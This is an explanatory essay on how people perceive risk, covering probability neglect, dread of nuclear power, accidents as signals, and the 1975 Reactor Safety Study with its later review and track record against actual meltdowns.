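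### When probability stops mattering

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue that people's responses to risk also depend on the emotion they feel when they choose, which can differ from their assessment of the danger. Emotion can easily be less sensitive to probability than that assessment is, because a person who pictures a burning reactor pictures much the same thing whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

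Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls the result probability neglect: when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and pay little attention to how likely it is. The standard demonstration comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For other people, the bad outcome was a $20 penalty. These are the median payments:

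| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.43 |

People who multiplied by probability would pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of a bad outcome as to avoid a 1% chance. Those facing a penalty paid 18 times as much, and those facing a shock paid less than one and a half times as much.

This is not just because people hate shocks. If each payment were the probability multiplied by what a certain shock is worth avoiding, the two answers would imply very different values:

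value implied at 1% = $7 ÷ 0.01 = $700

value implied at 99% = $10 ÷ 0.99 = $10.10

No single value for the shock fits both payments. Counting the shock as fifty times worse would multiply both expected payments by fifty, so their ratio would still be 99.

In prospect theory, an earlier psychological model, people give small probabilities more weight than they deserve, but a 1% chance gets the same weight whatever the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee argue that the weight depends on how much feeling the outcome arouses. When an outcome is emotional, people react strongly to its becoming possible and only weakly to further changes in its probability. People would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock, and most of that amount to avoid a 1% chance of one.

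Expected fatalities, by contrast, change in proportion to probability. If engineers make a reactor accident ten times less likely, the expected deaths from it fall to a tenth. People who respond to reactor accidents as these participants did to the shock would see almost no improvement.

It is less clear that emotion is the cause. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) offer a simpler explanation. They think the difference is between money and everything else, because people can work out 1% of $20 but not 1% of an electric shock. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also reported that people preferred an emotionally attractive prize when the chance of winning was low, but not when it was certain. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, found a small effect in the opposite direction, according to the *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.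 That test used prizes rather than shocks, but the emotion theory predicts the original results for both.

In *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014) asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different chances of side effects, and between pairs of cash losses that matched the amounts each student had named. Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. One drug has a 15% chance of causing fever and the other a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs and 2.50 francs, so the student should risk the insomnia. A student who ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome will risk the fever.

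The students picked the option with the better expected value in 61% of choices between cash losses and 49% of choices between side effects. In a later experiment, Pachur and colleagues tracked which information people looked at and found that they paid less attention to probabilities when the outcomes were side effects. This is good evidence that people neglect probability, but the experiment compares money with something that isn't money, so it doesn't answer McGraw, Shafir and Todorov's objection.

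*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment that comes closer, because the outcome is always cancer. Harvard law students were asked how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. With the plain description, the average payment was $59 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and $241 for a risk ten times as large. With the gruesome description, the averages were $211 and $250. If this result is real, emotion matters. But some groups had as few as 13 students, and the median payment for the gruesome cancer was higher for the smaller risk.

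How people learn about a risk also affects the weight they give to rare events. Slovic and Weber report that people usually overweight rare events when they read a description that states the probabilities, but underweight them when they learn from their own repeated choices. A rare event often does not occur in a short run of experience. Most drivers have made thousands of journeys without a serious crash, whereas almost everything people know about reactor accidents comes from descriptions.

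### Risks that other people impose

Lack of control could raise a risk rating by adding to fear, since people who live near a reactor can only hope that its operators are competent.

Control can also change the risk itself. The death rate on the roads is an average over drunk and sober drivers, and a sober driver who stays at home in fog faces less danger than average. Lederberg's contrast between household wiring and reactors rests on the same point. People who discount the average figure for driving but not for reactors may therefore be making a reasonable correction, although they probably can't all be safer than average.

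Anger may also affect how people judge a risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe an experiment in which Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman compared responses to radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements. Even when the statistical risk was the same, people saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat and were much more willing to act against it. They responded to a nuclear waste risk of 1 in 100,000 just as they did to one of 1 in 1,000,000, whereas their responses to radon varied with the size of the risk. The source of the radiation affected responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

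Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that people react more strongly to nuclear waste than to radon because they are outraged by a risk that comes from outside, while radon comes from their own basements. This is plausible, and the difference can't be about money, because both hazards are radiation. But nuclear waste also has a terrible reputation and people can blame somebody for it, so the comparison doesn't show which of these explains the difference.

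There is little evidence that control separately affects perceived risk, and even among people judging nuclear power the two were only weakly correlated. An experiment with invented hazards, of the kind Slovic and colleagues proposed, could test for an effect by holding the death rate constant and varying only whether the people exposed can do anything about the risk.

### Hiding the name

In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) asked 1,226 Americans to put together a mix of electricity sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone saw the same risk figures for each source, but only half saw that one of the sources was nuclear power. According to Dove and Clark's University of California San Diego article, *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, the figures included the number of deaths in the worst accident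 each technology had caused, so both groups had some idea of how bad an accident could be.

People who saw the technologies' names chose 6.6 percentage points less nuclear power, as a share of US electricity, than people who didn't. Abdulla and colleagues attribute the gap to dread, and calculate that it amounts to 40% less nuclear generation in 2050 than people would have chosen without dread. If both figures describe the same choice, nuclear power got about 16.5% of the mix without its name and 9.9% with it, since 6.6 is 40% of 16.5. Even the higher share would be less than the roughly one fifth of US electricity that Dove and Clark note nuclear power already supplied.

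The people in the experiment saw the risk figures, and the name still affected their choices. This is strong evidence that showing people the figures would not be enough to make them choose as much nuclear power as the figures alone would lead them to. Dove and Clark conclude that safer reactors and better publicity about their safety will not be enough on their own.

Dread may not explain the whole gap. People know things about nuclear power that accident figures don't include. It produces waste that someone must guard for thousands of years, and plutonium from that waste can be used in weapons. Finucane and colleagues put both facts in their high-risk text. Reactors are also expensive and slow to build. Clark's *U.S. Nuclear Power* describes another study, which Abdulla co-wrote, that found nuclear power would probably not do much to decarbonise the US energy system over the next three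 or four decades. A respondent who had read that study might choose less nuclear power without dreading it.

The names of the other sources may have mattered too. Dove and Clark's description suggests that the labelled group saw all of them, including solar. The shares had to add up to 100%, so anyone who chose more solar power because they liked it had to choose less of something else. People do like solar power. The Australian students in the experiment with the clock rated it highest in benefit and lowest in risk of all 23 items.

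Despite these objections, the effect of dread could be larger than 6.6 points. That figure is the net effect of everything people associate with the name. The name can also remind people of advantages, such as a steady supply of electricity at night, which would offset some of the effect of dread.

Researchers could give both groups the same figures for cost and construction time, then ask people how much they dread nuclear power. If dread causes the gap, the gap should be widest among the people who dread nuclear power most. Researchers can't also add waste and plutonium to the unnamed description, because everyone would recognise it as nuclear power.

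## How unfamiliarity changes the meaning of an accident

People can rate a poorly understood technology as fairly safe, as many did in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, and still react strongly to its first accident. When a technology has little track record, an accident is evidence about how often accidents will happen in future, so people may respond to the harm they expect as well as the harm already done.

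### What one death can reveal

Suppose a country's buses have had 400 fatal crashes in 20 years, each killing one person. The best estimate of the fatal crash rate is 20 a year. One more crash would raise that estimate to 20.05, an increase of 0.25%.

Now suppose a new type of power plant has just opened. Its designers calculate that a plant will have one fatal accident in 1,000 years. If they have overlooked a flaw, it will have one every 10 years. An outsider thinks there is a 5% chance of such a flaw. Then, in the plant's first year, an accident kills one worker. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new chance of a flaw:

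chance of a flaw = (0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) = 0.84

The chance rises from 5% to 84% because an accident in the first year is 100 times more likely if the design has a flaw. The expected accident rate for each plant rises too:

before: 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00595 a year, or one accident in 168 years

after: 0.84 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.001 = 0.084 a year, or one accident in 12 years

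If the country goes ahead with 50 of these plants and runs them for 30 years without fixing anything, and each accident kills one person, the expected deaths rise from about 9 to about 126. Over the same 30 years, the extra bus crash raises expected bus deaths by 1.5. Someone who reacts more strongly to the plant accident can still accept expected fatalities as a measure, because the accident has changed the probabilities used to calculate them.

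How much an accident changes people's estimates depends on how much they trusted the designers beforehand. An engineer who saw only a 0.1% chance of a flaw would go from expecting one accident in 910 years to expecting one in 100. The engineer and the outsider both reasoned correctly from the same accident, but their estimates still differ by a factor of eight.

A year without an accident has much less effect than an accident does. If the first year had passed safely, the outsider's 5% doubt would have fallen only to 4.5%, since even a flawed plant runs safely in most years.

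### Two studies of signal value

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff proposed in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that accidents act as signals of future trouble. An accident's signal value is the extent to which people see it as a sign that a hazard is worse than they had thought. The idea is based on two small studies, which Slovic and colleagues also describe in their review.

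In one, 21 women with a median age of 37 rated ten invented accidents. The researchers designed five of them to reveal little about future danger and five to reveal a lot:

| Little new information | Deaths | Much new information | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus skids on ice and leaves the road | 27 | Reactor core partly melts, with no radiation outside the plant | 1 |
| Dam collapses | 40 | Botulism in a well-known brand of food | 2 |
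| Two jumbo jets collide on a runway | 600 | Steering fails in a new model of car | 3 |
| Hundred-year flood | 2,700 | Genetic engineering workers catch a mysterious illness | 10 |
| Meteorite hits a stadium | 4,000 | Jet engine falls off during take-off | 300 |

The bus crash reveals that one stretch of road was icy. The steering failure suggests that every car of that model may be dangerous.

The women's ratings of how much suffering and grief each accident would cause closely tracked the number of deaths. The number of deaths was unrelated to their ratings of how worried they would be over the next few days, how many people should hear about the accident, or how much effort and money should go into investigating it and preventing another. Those ratings tracked how informative the women thought the accident was.

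The result for prevention is weaker than it looks, because the women may have wanted to spend money where it would help, and people can do little to stop a meteorite and not much more to stop a flood. That objection doesn't apply to the result for worry, or to the dam and the runway collision, which people can prevent.

The other study removed the death toll as an explanation. Seventy-eight university students considered accidents that killed only one or two people, involving 30 hazards that ranged from bicycles and power mowers to nerve gas and radioactive waste. They rated how far each accident would be a warning to society about similar or worse ones, and how serious it was overall. These are the correlations between the average signal ratings and other measures:

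| Measure | Correlation with signal value |
|---|---|
| Dread factor | .58 |
| Unknown factor | .71 |
| Both factors combined | .92 |
| Judged seriousness of the accident | .94 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the unknown factor accounts for about half of the variation in signal value and the dread factor for about a third. Unfamiliarity therefore matters more for signal value than it did for ratings of overall risk, as expected from the updating example. Dread also matters, because news that an accident is more likely is more important if the accident could be a catastrophe.

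The very high correlations may overstate how closely signal value and seriousness are related. They are based on average ratings for hazards that the researchers had picked from all four corners of the two-factor map, and such a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. The same students rated both signal value and seriousness, and may have seen little difference between the questions. The study is good evidence that people judge equally deadly accidents very differently, but ratings from 78 students can't show how closely a whole country's reaction would follow signal value.

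### Three Mile Island

The main real-world example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to one reactor's steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No gauge showed whether water still covered the reactor core. The operators didn't realise that cooling water was escaping and cut back the emergency supply. The core overheated and partly melted.

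The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody at the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the roughly two million people in the area received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. J. Samuel Walker's history *Three Mile Island* recounts that federal experts projected "less than one" fatal cancer over the lifetimes of everyone within fifty miles. Some later studies found higher cancer rates near the plant and others did not, but the measured doses make a large toll unlikely.

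The consequences were out of all proportion to that figure. The cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. The NRC changed its rules on plant design, operator training and emergency planning, placed at least two inspectors at every plant, and made more use of risk assessment to find weak points. Slovic and colleagues argue that the costs of stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more expensive construction far exceeded the direct costs of the accident. They think people took the accident as a warning that nobody understood the technology well enough to control it.

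That was a reasonable inference, since the control room staff did not know that their reactor was losing water. Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, reasoned similarly. When the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, complained that the plant's owner was short of technical ability, Thornburgh asked what that implied about how the NRC licensed plants. If the NRC had licensed one company that couldn't cope, it could have licensed others.

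But the accident did not cause all the industry's later troubles. Orders for new US reactors had already fallen from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey's earlier analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?*, gives several other causes. Growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7% a year to about 3%, which left utilities with too many power stations, and interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident. Nuclear costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident.

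Koomey also points out that some of the new regulation was justified, so its cost was part of the real cost of making reactors safe. The accident therefore illustrates a strong reaction to an event with few or no deaths, but it is a poor basis for estimating what that reaction cost.

### How a reaction spreads

Nearly everyone who learned about Three Mile Island heard about it from officials, reporters and neighbours, who had each chosen what to pass on. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out a framework for how this process can make the response to a hazard much stronger or weaker than experts would expect. They call both effects amplification, by analogy with a signal that passes through a series of transmitters. Their examples of a weakened response include smoking, radon in homes and driving without a seat belt.

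An event, such as an accident or a discovery of pollution, produces information that passes through "amplification stations", which include scientists, government agencies, news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. At each station, people notice only part of what reaches them, interpret it, draw conclusions, judge it by their own values, and pass on a new version. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people.

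Experts can be the first to select which risks the public hears about. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on contaminated food and water because people were anxious about them, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source of exposure. The public heard about the cancer risk from food and water, but not from the air.

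Kasperson and colleagues identify four features of information that can strengthen the response: how much of it there is, whether experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolises. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out a frightening report. They quote the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. The updating example gives one reason this might be true even for people who reason perfectly.

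In the next stage, people decide what the information means and what to do about it. They rely on mental shortcuts and their values, and political groups may take up the issue and harden their positions. People also judge the event's signal value, or whether it is a sign of worse to come. A place or technology can also acquire a stigma, so people avoid it without looking into the details.

People's responses then have effects of their own, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. Sales and house prices may fall, regulators may tighten their rules, and the effects may spread to other companies. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%.

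The response to an accident can even change the physical danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues describe these as by far the riskiest stages of operation.

### Whose estimate counts as the true one?

Saying that society has amplified a risk seems to imply that the risk had a correct size beforehand. Rayner and Rip objected to this in 1988, and Busby and Onggo develop the objection in *Managing the social amplification of risk* (2012). Experts often disagree about a new hazard, and sometimes they are wrong. Busby and Onggo argue that in such cases one can say only that each group *believes* the others are exaggerating the risk or playing it down.

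Researchers interviewed farmers, vets, officials, scientists, journalists and members of the public about diseases that spread from animals to people, such as bird flu. They had expected laypeople to correct their first impressions after hearing from experts, but found no evidence that they did. Both experts and laypeople kept their own views and found reasons why everyone else's were distorted. One group attributed official reassurance about a 2007 outbreak at a British poultry plant to a conspiracy between government and industry. Some people accused the media of sensationalism, while virologists thought journalists knew too little of the science to convey how serious the risk was.

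Kasperson and colleagues had denied from the start that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts. This denial doesn't fully answer the objection, because they set out to explain why hazards that experts assess as minor cause so much concern, which uses the experts' assessment as the baseline.

The worst scare at Three Mile Island shows why the baseline matters. On the Saturday after the accident, Hendrie told reporters he was worried about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor, and people in Pennsylvania began to panic. *Three Mile Island* recounts how NRC staff had mostly investigated what would happen if the hydrogen burned, without first asking whether there was any free oxygen to burn it. There was none, and by Sunday afternoon the experts agreed that the bubble could not explode. An industry adviser complained that the NRC had fallen below the standard of "sophomore-level nuclear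 engineering".

For a day or so, the public was frightened because it believed the regulator. The regulator was wrong about the hydrogen, but its mistake was evidence of how poorly it understood a damaged reactor.

The harm an accident has done is different from the risk of future accidents. Experts could measure the radiation from Three Mile Island, so they had a sound basis for calling the harm small. They had no comparable data for calculating the chance of a worse accident elsewhere. If the public was responding mainly to that chance, comparing its response with the number of cancers can't show that it exaggerated the danger.

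Critics also doubt that anyone can test the framework. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2022 review and call it a framework, not a theory. They report that researchers who applied it to the US opioid crisis found it useful for organising the history but not for judging whether society had responded appropriately. Research published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) likewise found that it was useful for raising questions but did not fully explain the media's influence, partly because people combine what they read with their own experience. The framework helps identify what to look for after an accident, but it does not predict which accidents will cause an outcry.

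### Why the death toll is not enough

Some analysts have tried to allow for the public's response to disasters by adjusting the death toll. With N for the number of deaths, they propose:

social cost = N^α

If α is 1, every death counts equally. If α is 2, one accident that kills ten people counts as much as 100 accidents that kill one person each. Values above 1 give large accidents the extra weight many people want them to have.

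No value of α can account for the students' ratings. One death gives a social cost of 1 whatever α is, so a bicycle accident and a reactor accident that each kill one person have the same social cost. Any other function of N alone, however complicated, would also give the two accidents equal values. For Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths, N^α gives a social cost of zero.

In the study of ten accidents, the death toll closely matched the expected grief, which falls mainly on the victims' families and friends. It does not predict the wider response, such as public worry, new regulation and damage to an industry, because that response also depends on what people think the accident reveals.

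Slovic and colleagues conclude that it may be worth spending a great deal to prevent small but frightening reactor accidents. Finding the cause of an accident quickly can also reduce the public's response. If investigators showed that the worker at the new power plant died because of a faulty part that no other plant used, the accident would be only weak evidence of a flaw in the design. The outsider's estimate would fall back towards one accident in 168 years, provided the outsider believed the investigators.

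## Why the reactor accident figures failed to persuade

Before Three Mile Island, the US government had tried to settle the argument over reactor safety by calculating the risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The study concluded that reactor accidents were far less of a danger than car crashes, fires or hurricanes. Opposition to nuclear power continued, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, the most widely read part of the study.

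People may have rejected the figures because they cared about things the figures left out, as the surveys of dread suggest. But the figures also had technical faults, and the agency that commissioned them was promoting nuclear power at the time. The study's history helps separate these explanations.

### Why the government wanted the figures

In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, called such an accident extremely unlikely but had no way to calculate its probability. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts the AEC's attempts to do so. An update begun in 1964 raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had grown.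 One contractor thought that a major accident might happen as often as once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year in a country with 1,000 reactors. Another estimate implied that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had only one major accident. The AEC's staff considered these estimates useless, and the AEC did not release the update.

By 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was under pressure to study reactor accidents again. A senator had asked for the unpublished update of its earlier study, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why the AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental reports. The AEC recruited an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a new study. One of its advisers, Stephen Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

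People at the AEC wanted different things from the study. Saul Levine, who ran the project day to day, hoped for a tool that would help regulators find weaknesses in reactors. The general manager hoped to "bury" the Brookhaven report. James Ramey, a commissioner, saw a chance to reassure the public, and joked that he would be against the study if it showed the loss of a single life. He had the staff plan a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, and this section became the executive summary.

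### How to calculate an accident that hasn't happened

No American commercial reactor of the type Rasmussen studied had melted down, so his team couldn't estimate the risk by counting past meltdowns, as one can with road deaths. They used probabilistic risk assessment, estimating how often each part of a system fails and working out which combinations of failures cause an accident.

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and traces it back to its possible causes. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. Cooling is lost only if one pump fails *and* the other does too:

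chance of losing cooling = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the reactor needed both pumps, it would lose cooling if one *or* the other failed:

chance of losing cooling = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50

A real fault tree contains a great many of these "and" and "or" connections.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on the pumps failing independently. Suppose that one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something that stops both, such as a fire in cables they share. Then:

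chance of losing cooling = 0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925

Only a tenth of each pump's failures have a shared cause, but these common-cause failures make the loss of cooling almost 11 times more likely. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many backup systems at once.

Rasmussen's team also used event trees, which start with a fault such as a burst pipe and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. For the accidents that released radioactivity, the team calculated the harm under 140,000 combinations of release, weather and nearby population.

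### What the study found

The team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, the chance of a meltdown somewhere was 1 in 200 each year. This was far higher than the one in a million nuclear experts had become used to quoting. But the team also calculated that a meltdown would most likely kill no one, and put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people soon after at 1 in 100 million per reactor per year.

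The executive summary compared these results with other disasters in the United States:

| Event | 100 or more deaths, once in | 1,000 or more deaths, once in |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| Fire | 7 years | 200 years |
| Hurricane | 5 years | 25 years |
| Earthquake | 20 years | 50 years |
| Meteorite | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | 100,000 years | 1,000,000 years |

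The summary put an individual's yearly chance of death at 1 in 4,000 from motor vehicles, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from reactor accidents.

The figure of 1 in 5 billion is hard to reconcile with another estimate in the same summary, of about two reactor deaths a year among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a plant. That works out at 1 in 7.5 million for each of them, more than 600 times as high. The difference is probably due to later deaths from cancer. According to a footnote, the graphs comparing reactors with other disasters included only deaths soon after an accident, and the same seems to be true of the 1 in 5 billion figure. The team estimated that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would kill fewer than ten people at first but cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, or about 5,100 in total if that rate lasted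 for 30 years.

Rasmussen's team wrote that they had not judged whether the risk was acceptable. But the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, called the study "soundly based and impressive" in its press release and said the risk was very low compared with other risks.

### What the reviewers found

The Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society and the Union of Concerned Scientists examined the study, and the Union's *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) disputed the NRC's claims. Congressman Morris Udall also objected that people were using the study to help pass a law limiting what companies would have to pay after a nuclear accident. The NRC responded to his letters in July 1977 by appointing a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included people who had criticised the study and people who had defended it.

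*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method of Rasmussen's study and called the study a "conscientious and honest effort". The reviewers couldn't tell whether its probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the figure was much less precise than Rasmussen's team had claimed. The study's executive summary allowed for probabilities being wrong by a factor of five in either direction, and the reviewers thought such ranges "greatly understated" the uncertainty.

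Lewis and colleagues gave several damning examples. To show that fault trees work, Rasmussen's staff had cited 50 cases in which predicted failure rates came within a factor of four of the real ones. The cases involved simple devices such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part with a known rate. Asked about contaminated groundwater, the staff had also said that the radioactive strontium reaching a small river would stay well below the legal limit. Using the study's own numbers, Lewis and colleagues calculated that it would be ten times over the limit.

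Common-cause failures were a more general weakness. Rasmussen's team often estimated their probability by multiplying the lowest possible value by the highest and taking the square root. For the two pumps, the lowest is 0.0001, if they fail independently, and the highest is 0.01, if they always fail together, so the estimate is 0.001. That is close to the answer for pumps with shared cables, but the estimate would be the same if they shared none. The reviewers rejected the method. The team had also used it for earthquakes, even though an earthquake shakes the whole plant at once.

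Other faults in the calculations made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The calculations underestimated how much operators can help by improvising during an accident, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done, and used cautious regulatory assumptions for many uncertain values.

The review criticized the executive summary most harshly. Outside experts had repeatedly asked Rasmussen's team to label the deaths in its graphs "early fatalities", so that readers would know the graphs left out cancer deaths, but the team never did. Lewis and colleagues concluded that the summary described the study poorly, played down the uncertainty and had "lent itself to misuse". They added that nobody should judge nuclear power by accident deaths and damage alone, since its cost, its effect on the environment and the spread of nuclear weapons matter too.

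### The NRC changes its mind

The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979. In a policy statement later circulated by one of its staff lawyers (Lewis, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary. It also said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but it supported wider use of the method.

Harold Lewis explained the decision a few days later in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. He thought people now knew less about how safe nuclear power was, not that it was less safe than they had believed. Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists thought the industry's claim to have proved reactors safe had been "demolished". John Taylor of Westinghouse, which built reactors, replied that the industry's safety standards were older than the study and did not depend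 on it.

Admitting more uncertainty can raise the expected number of accidents even if the central estimate stays the same. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is equally likely to be 1 in 20,000, five times that or a fifth of that. The average is about 1 in 9,700. If the factor is 50 instead of five, the average is about 1 in 1,200, because the high value rises by much more than the low value can fall. Anyone who multiplies probabilities by deaths should therefore be more worried by a very uncertain estimate than by a precise one with the same central value.

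The industry answered that the study's middle value was too high. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report by Science Applications, Inc. for the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too pessimistic, and at worst less than four times too optimistic. It also argued that the study's error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13. The industry and the reviewers disagreed about the direction of the error but agreed that the study had claimed too much precision.

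Two months after the NRC's statement, the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident badly damaged the claim that reactors were safe, but it restored the study's reputation among engineers. Regulators had concentrated on huge pipe breaks, whereas Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed a great deal to the risk of a meltdown. Both played a part at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the official investigations called for more risk assessment, and that by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. The NRC still gives risk assessment a major role.

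The method is better at finding weak points than at producing one overall figure. An engineer deciding which of two valves to fix first needs to know which is more likely to fail, and an error that affects both estimates equally won't change the answer. Rasmussen's team had already traced the largest contribution to meltdown risk in one type of reactor to a problem with its check valves, and the affected plants had dealt with it before the review came out.

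### Predicted and actual meltdowns

The study's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 years of operation has held up fairly well. At the time of the review, the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year each). At the study's rate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 1.5%, so Three Mile Island came surprisingly early. But American plants have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without another commercial meltdown. The same rate gives 0.25 expected meltdowns in that time and a 22% chance of at least one.

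Power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, in which Rasmussen's estimate predicts one meltdown on average. Four water-cooled reactors of the general types he studied have melted, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima in 2011. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so it is fairer to count two accidents. If the estimate were right, the chance of two or more would be 26%. Four independent meltdowns would be strong evidence that the estimate was too low, because the chance of four or more would be only 2%. This count leaves out Chernobyl, a reactor of a Soviet design that the study didn't cover.

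The industry's correction seems to fit the accident record worse than the estimate by Rasmussen's team. If meltdowns were 12 times rarer than the team estimated, the chance of two or more by now would be about 0.3%. The comparison is rough because it treats reactors of many ages and designs as alike, even though many became safer after Three Mile Island.

Fukushima is also consistent with the study's claim that most meltdowns kill few people. *The Social Acceptance Challenge* (National Academies, 2023) reports that researchers expect few deaths, if any, from radiation there. But the loss of land was worse than the study predicted. Its largest accident would have forced people out of 290 square miles, while the evacuation zones around Fukushima covered more than 400, although three reactors contributed to the contamination.

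None of this tests the comparison with meteorites, which depended on accidents with at least 1,000 early deaths. The team expected one such accident in 100 million reactor-years, and the record so far is about 5,000 times too short to check that estimate.

### Dread, uncertainty and distrust

The NRC withdrew its endorsement because technical experts had found that the study understated its uncertainty, not because the public dreaded radiation. People who doubted the figures in 1975 may have had poor reasons, but they were right that the NRC had shown too much confidence in the figures. Explaining the study's failure only by the public's psychology leaves this out.

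Understated uncertainty can't be the whole explanation either. Few members of the public can have followed an argument about square roots and common-cause failures, and Wellock notes that support for nuclear power declined throughout the 1970s, before the review had finished its work. There is also direct evidence that people judge reactors by more than accident figures. In the survey of 1978, nuclear power scored near the bad end of almost every scale. In the experiment that hid the name of the technology, people chose about 26% nuclear power without the name and 19% with it, according to the National Academies. (The 40% loss of nuclear generation that Abdulla and colleagues calculated must therefore describe something other than this choice.)

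The AEC's own records give grounds for distrusting it as a promoter, because they show that its leaders wanted a favourable result. Kendall said on television that they "very badly needed" a report calling reactors safe, and that they got one. But he also said that he didn't consider the study dishonest, and Udall agreed. Rasmussen's estimate for meltdowns was also about 50 times higher than the one in a million the AEC was hoping for, which would be surprising in a study written to please it. The AEC's wish to promote reactors seems to have influenced the executive summary much more than the calculations.

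The records show what officials wanted, but not whether ordinary people rejected the figures for that reason. Later research on how people respond to risk comparisons and to the organisations behind them gives some indication.

### When comparisons backfire

Fischhoff (1995) describes the history of risk communication as a series of strategies, each of which experts hoped would be enough. They began by getting the numbers right. Then they told people the numbers, explained what the numbers meant, and pointed out that people already accepted similar risks. The executive summary combined all four strategies.

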